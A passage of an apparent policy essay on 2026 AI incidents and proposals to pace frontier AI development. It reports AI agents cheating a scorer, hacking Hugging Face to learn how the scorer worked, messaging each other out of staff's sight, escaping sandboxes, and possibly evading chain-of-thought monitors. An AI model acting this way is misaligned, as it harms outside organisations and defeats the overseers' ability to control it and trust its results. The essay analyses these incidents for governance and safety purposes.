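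Most of these agents had already obtained the answers to their problems by cheating. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack earned them no extra points. About 93% of the problems they discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

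| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service, and security staff start repairs without recognising the wider problem |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
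| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and then to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face did limited direct damage but required a larger clean-up. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later finding that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that staff rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure, partly because they could not always tell malicious code from harmless test material. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the agents also got into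 four accounts at other services. OpenAI paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

The delay in identifying the attacker may be the most worrying part. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had broken in, but not whose they were. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. This confusion did little harm between two friendly American companies. If the agents had broken into a Chinese military laboratory, an American company might have denied involvement in good faith while Beijing decided how to respond.

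### What would have stopped the agents

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the system had cheated at a task it was given, so it had not "gone rogue". Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* also plays down the more dramatic claims. According to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026), Neil Chilson of the nonprofit Abundance Institute told a House committee that people had designed the test environment, set the objectives and supervised the runs.

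Chilson is right about who was responsible, but the agents were also misaligned. In their written reasoning, they sometimes described the attack as probably unauthorised, but they continued anyway. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part. A model that reliably did what its developers intended would have stopped when it could not solve the problem honestly.

OpenAI could also have used two safeguards it already had, neither of which was running during these evaluations. In a test after the incident, the instructions and software that surround its public models reduced the model's likelihood of compromising infrastructure by a factor of up to 100 or more. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using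 what it learned from this incident. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found several ways an agent could still have avoided the monitoring that OpenAI had in place on 21 July.

Slower development would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time well. The company had about six weeks between the first warning and the attack, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. In 1955, a warning about the polio vaccine also failed to reach the people who needed it in time. Better monitoring and a clear duty to report warnings would probably have helped most. A law requiring safety tests before release would not have covered this model.

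Other developers have had similar failures. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. Some cases involved simpler human mistakes. OpenAI describes a test by an outside company, Irregular, that was accidentally connected to the internet. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, so the model attacked the real website.

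### Inquiries, but few new rules

Governments were quick to investigate but slow to make rules. In August, Alabama began investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Later that month, a nonprofit sued for a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

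Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies. Until then, the Commission had only asked them for information. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of annual sales but exempts some research, and the agents escaped during research.

American law has a different gap because the main federal hacking statute requires intent, and in many of these cases no human told the agent to break in. Hawley wants developers to pay for whatever damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, proposed to the Senate that developers be strictly liable (liable even without intent or carelessness) when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists liability among the questions the incident left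 unresolved.

In November three members of Congress outlined a bill that would make developers publish and follow safety frameworks. Representative Eric Burlison objected that a regulation might take two or three years to write, by which time the technology would look entirely different. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but it is less convincing against liability or a duty to report incidents, because neither depends on how a particular model works. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* notes that the Trump administration's plan for testing models before release is voluntary.

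### The PHP emergency

PHP, a free programming language maintained by volunteers, runs on roughly 70% of websites whose language outsiders can identify, according to The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell, and why did it force websites around the world*. In 2026 the security firms Calif and Wiz used AI tools to find two flaws in PHP that had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. Either flaw could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in, according to Free Press Journal's *PHP Security Vulnerabilities Explained*.

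Calif was working with Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives researchers AI tools to find and fix flaws in widely used software. Calif found the more serious flaw in August, and a coalition then spent about two months preparing a fix, according to TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live*. The PHP Foundation planned to announce the flaws and the fix together in late October. Details leaked on 20 October, and the PHP project released its patches the next day.

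Several governments told organisations to take their systems offline if they could not patch them immediately. TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis* reports that 32 British government services were offline. Business Today's *What is PHP, and why did a decades old programming language take* lists Dutch hospital websites and the Port of Rotterdam among the affected sites, and says an American software company warned of payroll delays. Most of this disruption came from precautions rather than attacks.

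Amazon detected an attempted attack on a decoy system on 17 October, four days before the public announcement, according to Mint's *Why a PHP bug is a business risk*. One security researcher warned that every vulnerable server on the internet could be compromised next. This had not happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reported successful attacks on deliberately vulnerable decoys but no mass exploitation. Many servers may stay exposed for much longer. Mint cites an estimate that 1.5 million of 2.6 million hosts run versions of PHP for which no fix exists.

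Better alignment would have made no difference here, because the AI tools did what their users wanted. Slower AI would have left the flaws hidden for longer, which would have been safe only as long as attackers couldn't find them either. Institutions had more room to improve, since many organisations did not know where they were using PHP, and much of the web relied on a small group of volunteers to fix PHP.

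Suppose AI tools find 100 serious flaws a month and maintainers can fix 80. After a year, 240 known flaws remain unfixed. Cutting discoveries to 80 a month would stop the backlog from growing. Raising fixes to 100 a month would also stop it, and would repair 240 more flaws a year. Slowing discovery is the better choice only if maintainers can't increase their capacity quickly enough and attackers also have to slow down.

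### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack, though many people suspected AI. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its own outage.

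The Associated Press found an indirect link between AI progress and the outages. Organisations are hurrying to patch flaws that AI has found, and a hasty patch can break a working system. The US director of national intelligence gave this as the reason for the NSA's outage. So the pace of AI was partly responsible for one outage in the group, and the rest are weak evidence of chaos risk, though they show how much damage ordinary faults can cause. Slowing AI would not have helped most of the people stuck at airports, but spare systems and staff to test patches would have helped whatever the cause.

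### Attacks on new cryptography

Large quantum computers could break much of the encryption now in use, so governments are adopting replacements. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that one researcher and its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

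Halving a scheme's key strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the work needed to attack it from about 2¹²⁸ operations to 2⁶⁴, the square root of that number. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Nobody had deployed it, so it didn't have to be replaced. Reviews before adoption are meant to catch such flaws, and faster AI made this one better. If the attack had come ten years later, HAWK might have been protecting software updates and bank transfers.

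On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on geometric problems in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly than exponentially with problem size. At n = 1,000, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹, while n^(log₂ n), a typical quasi-polynomial, is about 10³⁰.

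A panel of cryptographers found that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main US standards. But the panel expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to the new systems, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026). On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards.

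In the same week, American officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). The public cannot check this judgement while the discoveries remain secret.

The institutions did well here. They had open competitions, outside experts who could respond within days, and a replacement programme already under way. But a serious attack on a deployed standard would be much harder to handle than the PHP flaws. Replacing cryptography takes years, and a new standard can't protect messages that an attacker has already copied. If AI began to break standards faster than governments could replace them, slower AI progress would help more than any improvement in how governments respond.

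### Hundreds of mathematics papers at once

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them (0.4%) the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026), though one day is not long enough to find every mistake. About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proofs, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), which leaves roughly 400 without one. An expert who needed a week to check each of those would take nearly eight years.

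In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists had already objected to the companies' approach. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that the real goal is understanding and that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Authorship is also in dispute. Thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration that reserves it for humans, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author.

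The benefits are large. In November, Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof had 17 million lines of code, and specialists certified it the next day because a computer could check every line. Slower AI would have given mathematicians more time to adapt but would also have delayed results like this one. Journals and universities could fix much of the problem by asking for computer-checkable proofs and rewarding people who explain machine-made results.

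This dispute has put nobody in danger, but it matters for Leike's plan for an AI alignment researcher. Machine-written research is easiest to check in mathematics. Alignment research has no equivalent of a proof checker, so if an AI produced hundreds of alignment papers in a day, people would have to trust most of them without checking them or leave them unused.

### How reassuring is the record?

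An optimist can fairly say that institutions coped. Developers fixed PHP before anyone reported mass attacks, the main cryptographic standards remained secure, and AI solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. These results are evidence that not every jump in capability leads to disorder.

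The known cases are less reassuring about misaligned agents. OpenAI's agents were only trying to get a better test score, and they ran their destructive cloud commands as simulations, according to Forlini. Agents with a more harmful aim might have done far more damage in the days before anyone identified them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. It is too early to know whether it will be. Senator Andy Kim's concern that many incidents never become public is a good reason not to treat the known cases as the full record.

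The attack on Hugging Face also strengthened calls for a slowdown. Another response is to build defences sooner.

### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, such as secure operating systems, air filtering and early detection of epidemics. This resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin puts more weight on spreading power widely. He worries that a central authority strong enough to control dangerous technology could itself become dangerous.

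The Hugging Face attack gives some support to this view. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained attack code. It had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Defenders need access to capable AI, though attackers can download the same model. Verified access for hospitals, software maintainers and security teams would avoid some of this problem, but it would let companies decide who counts as a defender.

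*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves et al., 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems exist gets harder as more developers can build them, so societies also need ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. For PHP, this would mean retiring unsupported versions, installing patches quickly and keeping essential services running while websites are down.

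Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If frontier developers give defenders early access, defenders have about half a year before anyone can download a similar model. That is easily enough time for a fix like the PHP coalition's, which took about two months to prepare. It may not be enough to replace old servers, and it is certainly not enough to replace cryptography.

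If every developer slowed down, defenders would have more time. If only the leading companies did, other developers might catch up, and defenders would lose some of their head start.

Defences of this kind are also less useful against a misaligned system inside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. The company's main remedy is more chain-of-thought monitoring, which Pachocki considers less and less reliable. At the Senate hearing, a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing group Apollo Research, how soon AI systems would communicate in ways people can't clearly interpret. According to Liu, he answered "Minus 12 months" and said researchers had no reliable technical solution.

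## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 to slow AI until conditions are met

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major laboratory stopped. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown made little sense then because researchers had no use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could barely act in the world, he writes, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that developers should slow down to allow time for this.

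Most of the newer proposals call for "pacing", which means limiting how fast frontier capability rises without necessarily stopping it. Their supporters explain how to slow AI down in far more detail than how to tell when to speed up again.

In their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called for a treaty to halt AI development. The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence a month later. In July 2026 employees of the frontier companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Two research groups then worked out what pacing could involve. The AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a report with 23 recommendations. Amodei proposed a three-step plan in September and an outline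 for legislation on 30 November.

| Proposal | Condition for going ahead | Who judges | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | People know how to build superintelligence safely | Unclear, though an international body enforces the halt | No more capable AI, and monitors watch the chips |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Nobody named | Only superintelligence is off limits |
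| Employees' letter | None yet | Nobody named | Development continues while governments prepare |
| AI Futures Project's risk limit | Estimated existential risk stays below a monthly maximum | Outside assessors working inside the companies | Companies go as fast as the limit allows |
| Institute for Progress's thresholds | The riskiest automated research becomes safer | Government, after careful analysis | Staff and computing power move to other work |
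| Amodei's legislation | Safety improves in step with capability | A qualified government agency | Progress continues more slowly |

### Bans without an end date

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Under the ban, companies could still develop and sell weaker AI.

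These two tests roughly match the problems of alignment and politics, but public support is only part of a political settlement. Most people could want superintelligence while two governments were still prepared to fight over it. The signatories also didn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, or which countries' publics must agree. AI researchers disagree so widely about the danger that a strict test might be impossible to pass, and a lax one could let company scientists outvote their critics. A regular survey of independent specialists and votes in several countries would make the conditions more precise. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of American adults wanted no superhuman AI until it had been shown to be safe, or wanted none at all.

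Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, so they want to stop well short of it. They suggest nobody should own more than about eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban research into more efficient training methods, because these would let people do more with fewer chips. If a country refused to close a secret data centre, other countries would have to be willing to destroy it, with air strikes if necessary.

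Yudkowsky and Soares set no date for lifting the ban. They suggest that one way out is to use biotechnology to make people more intelligent, in the hope that those people could solve alignment. This might take decades, and governments would have to enforce the treaty the whole time. Even a very long delay is worth it if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, but if they are wrong, many people would die while waiting for better medicine, and the treaty would prevent many of the experiments that could reveal the mistake.

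Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Because the ban would be permanent, the bill needs no test for when development could resume, although a later Congress could repeal it.

### Preparing to slow down later

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they pointed out that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories, and the total later passed 1,300.

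In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the modest request made this level of support possible. People could sign the letter without agreeing on how great the risk was or whether it was time to act. But the signatories left the hardest decisions for later, including what would trigger or end a slowdown.

The Institute for Progress proposes that the government identify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as running existing models for customers, building new applications, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development would give up little by accepting this plan, since they expect nobody to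 reach the thresholds.

The institute also wants to keep open the option of an international agreement. It recommends building a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify and giving the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. Both would be useful even if the risk turned out to be small.

Of these proposals, this one comes closest to solving the problems first and then going fast. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by the institute's researchers Fist and Khan, argues that with the right preparation, AI could progress faster than it does today and its benefits could spread more widely. The restricted research could resume once safety work had made it less dangerous. But the institute has not proposed thresholds or defined how much safer the research must become. If officials set a threshold too high, a company that crossed it might already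 have the system they were worried about.

### Limits on computing power, models and risk

The AI Futures Project offers four options. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing power for external inference (running existing models for outside customers). Companies would still earn money, but they could not train new models. They could weaken the pause by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. The group therefore sees this as a stopgap.

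The second option would allow some research. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because many projects are both. The group would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used this share for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The required safety share could start at 5% and rise to 25% if the rule seemed to work. The main drawback is that companies might keep their best methods out of published experiments, making the safety research less relevant to their real systems.

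The third option limits which models can help with AI research. For example, a company could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get each model before it helped to build the next one. The more AI speeds up research, the more severe this restriction becomes, so it is strictest when progress is most dangerous.

The group prefers the fourth option in principle. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's existential risk over the coming period, and the government would set a maximum. A company with strong evidence of safety could go faster. Companies would also have more reason to use safer but less efficient methods, or to withdraw a model caught misbehaving, than they would under a fixed limit on computing power.

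The group illustrates the risk limit with invented figures. In its example, AI developed at full speed would take 1.5 years to go from fully automating programming to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Risk limits might reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, the group calculates an average risk of roughly 1% a month, which it admits is enormous. By comparison, US aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

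A monthly limit on risk also doesn't cap the total risk. A 75% risk over 18 months at full speed is about 7.4% a month. Three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk would together run about 3% a month, which is much lower, but their total risk would still reach 40% after about 17 months and 66% after three years. To keep the total low, the limit would have to become stricter over time, or the dangerous period would have to end soon.

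The risk limit includes a rule for speeding up that would let companies advance whenever assessors judged it safe enough. But the group would also let the government relax the limit if China accelerated, so American companies might speed up because a rival had become more reckless. The assessors would face heavy pressure from companies, and a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. A rule about computing power is less precise but harder to abuse.

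In this plan, the United States acts first. The group's earlier plan, *AI 2040*, begins with an agreement between the United States and China. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes it as a pause of a couple of years in frontier research, during which existing models and new data centres would still produce rapid economic growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that its members were "not exactly de-growthers".

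### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer of 2026 because it is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers spent it on alignment.

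The first step in his plan is to place outside evaluators permanently inside every frontier company, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would have roughly an employee's access, report incidents, and examine both how a company trains its models and the finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed. This step would not slow AI development by itself, but it would let rivals check whether a company had kept a promise to slow down. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have not yet given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

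In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wants governments to help, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him urging companies to start setting voluntary standards at once, since passing laws can take time.

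The third step is coordination with China and other authoritarian governments. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Amodei suggests four levels of coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One idea is a speed limit on AI self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War treaties that capped the superpowers' missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the data centres could tell the difference, but the Chinese and US governments would both have to let them in.

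Anthropic had already acknowledged that a real pause would require several leading laboratories in multiple countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's statement.

### A legal speed limit

In November Amodei proposed requirements that Congress could impose on American frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes them in detail. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control, and regulators could block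 a release, a training run or internal use. Embedded evaluators would also become compulsory.

The most novel requirement is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build later frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the requirement to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from accelerating.

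If a model could build its successor in 30 days, the cycle could repeat about 12 times a year without a wait, four times with a 60-day wait, three times with a 90-day wait, and about once under the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule. But none of these rules limits how much more capable each new model can be, so one very large jump could still overwhelm the people studying the new model.

Amodei's last requirement is meant to deal with such jumps. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that exceeded certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. In principle, companies could speed up as soon as their safeguards were good enough. But Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency. Capability is also hard to measure. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that nobody can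 measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could deliberately make models underperform in tests, but thinks auditors could probably detect it.

Measuring whether safety has kept up is even harder. Without a theory that predicts how models will behave in unfamiliar situations, an agency might have to approve a model because it had found no fault in it, which is much weaker evidence of safety than a positive reason to think the model is safe.

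Amodei's proposals have become stricter over the year. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that an earlier Anthropic framework included mandatory outside testing and a power to block models. It covered companies that trained models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. In September, Anthropic shared a draft bill with congressional offices, which drew strong criticism for overriding some state laws on AI safety. The Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model under that draft, according to a statement by Anthropic's head of federal affairs reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed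 in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm.

### What companies have done

OpenAI has paused some of its training more than once. Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced the company to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, on models it intended to release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The headline suggests that Meta sped up.

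In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

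OpenAI therefore had a reasonably clear purpose for its pause, and like the biologists at Asilomar, it resumed because it thought it could contain the danger. But it judged its own work, and the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which had found weaknesses in its systems earlier in the year, had not verified that OpenAI had fixed them. The pause also lasted only eleven days, which was long enough to improve security but too short for anyone to solve the underlying problem of why models try to escape.

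Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wants better alignment and protection for the model's weights, the files that anyone would need to copy it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 will follow. Diario TI adds that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

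As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law, and about a twentieth of the AI Futures Project's nine months. Amodei argues that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial sacrifice for one company, but it is a tiny delay for the world as a whole. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and so does everyone else's. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

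The delay could achieve more if others copied it. Ghaffary and Metz report in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that, before Amodei's September essay, Altman told staff OpenAI might slow down together with several rivals, though some might refuse. They also quote Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model inside a laboratory, and it could increase the power of the few people with access.

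The companies' one joint commitment with the government is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed on 29 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company developing frontier models is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees everything. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or testing method. It could make companies more careful, but it does not require any of them to slow down, so it needs no condition for speeding up.

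### Trump, Sacks and China

Amodei quickly won public support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. President Trump rejected the idea within days. The New Indian Express reported that he called fears about AI a "hoax", argued that "whoever wins AI, wins", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He still supports rapid development and more data centres. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that his adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

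Trump's worry about China would be a decisive reason not to slow down if AI were safe and slowing down meant losing a winnable race to a rival. Amodei partly shares this worry, and opposes a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He hopes to give American companies time to be careful by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres, and stopping its companies from training models on the outputs of American models.

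But that time is limited. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Four successive waits of 60 to 90 days would take 8 to 12 months, enough to use up the whole lead if all other work stopped during them. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to copy and fewer discoveries to steal. This is plausible while China is behind, but the effect shrinks as China catches up.

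Export controls could also make agreement harder. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's call as an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and exclude it from global governance. China has its own plan for a global AI cooperation organisation, and its top diplomat said it was speeding up the work, according to Semafor. Before the September talks between the United States and China, the Center for American Progress argued that American officials should use them to discuss the danger of losing control of AI and steps to moderate its speed. A government that thinks it may lose control of its own systems has a reason to slow down even if it distrusts its rival. Sharing evidence about incidents might help persuade Beijing of that danger, which chip controls do not do.

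### Antitrust and the power of regulators

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one.

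The subscribers' general concern is reasonable, because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly usually harm customers. Most antitrust experts who answered a survey for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would avoid much of the problem, because rivals would not have to negotiate limits among themselves.

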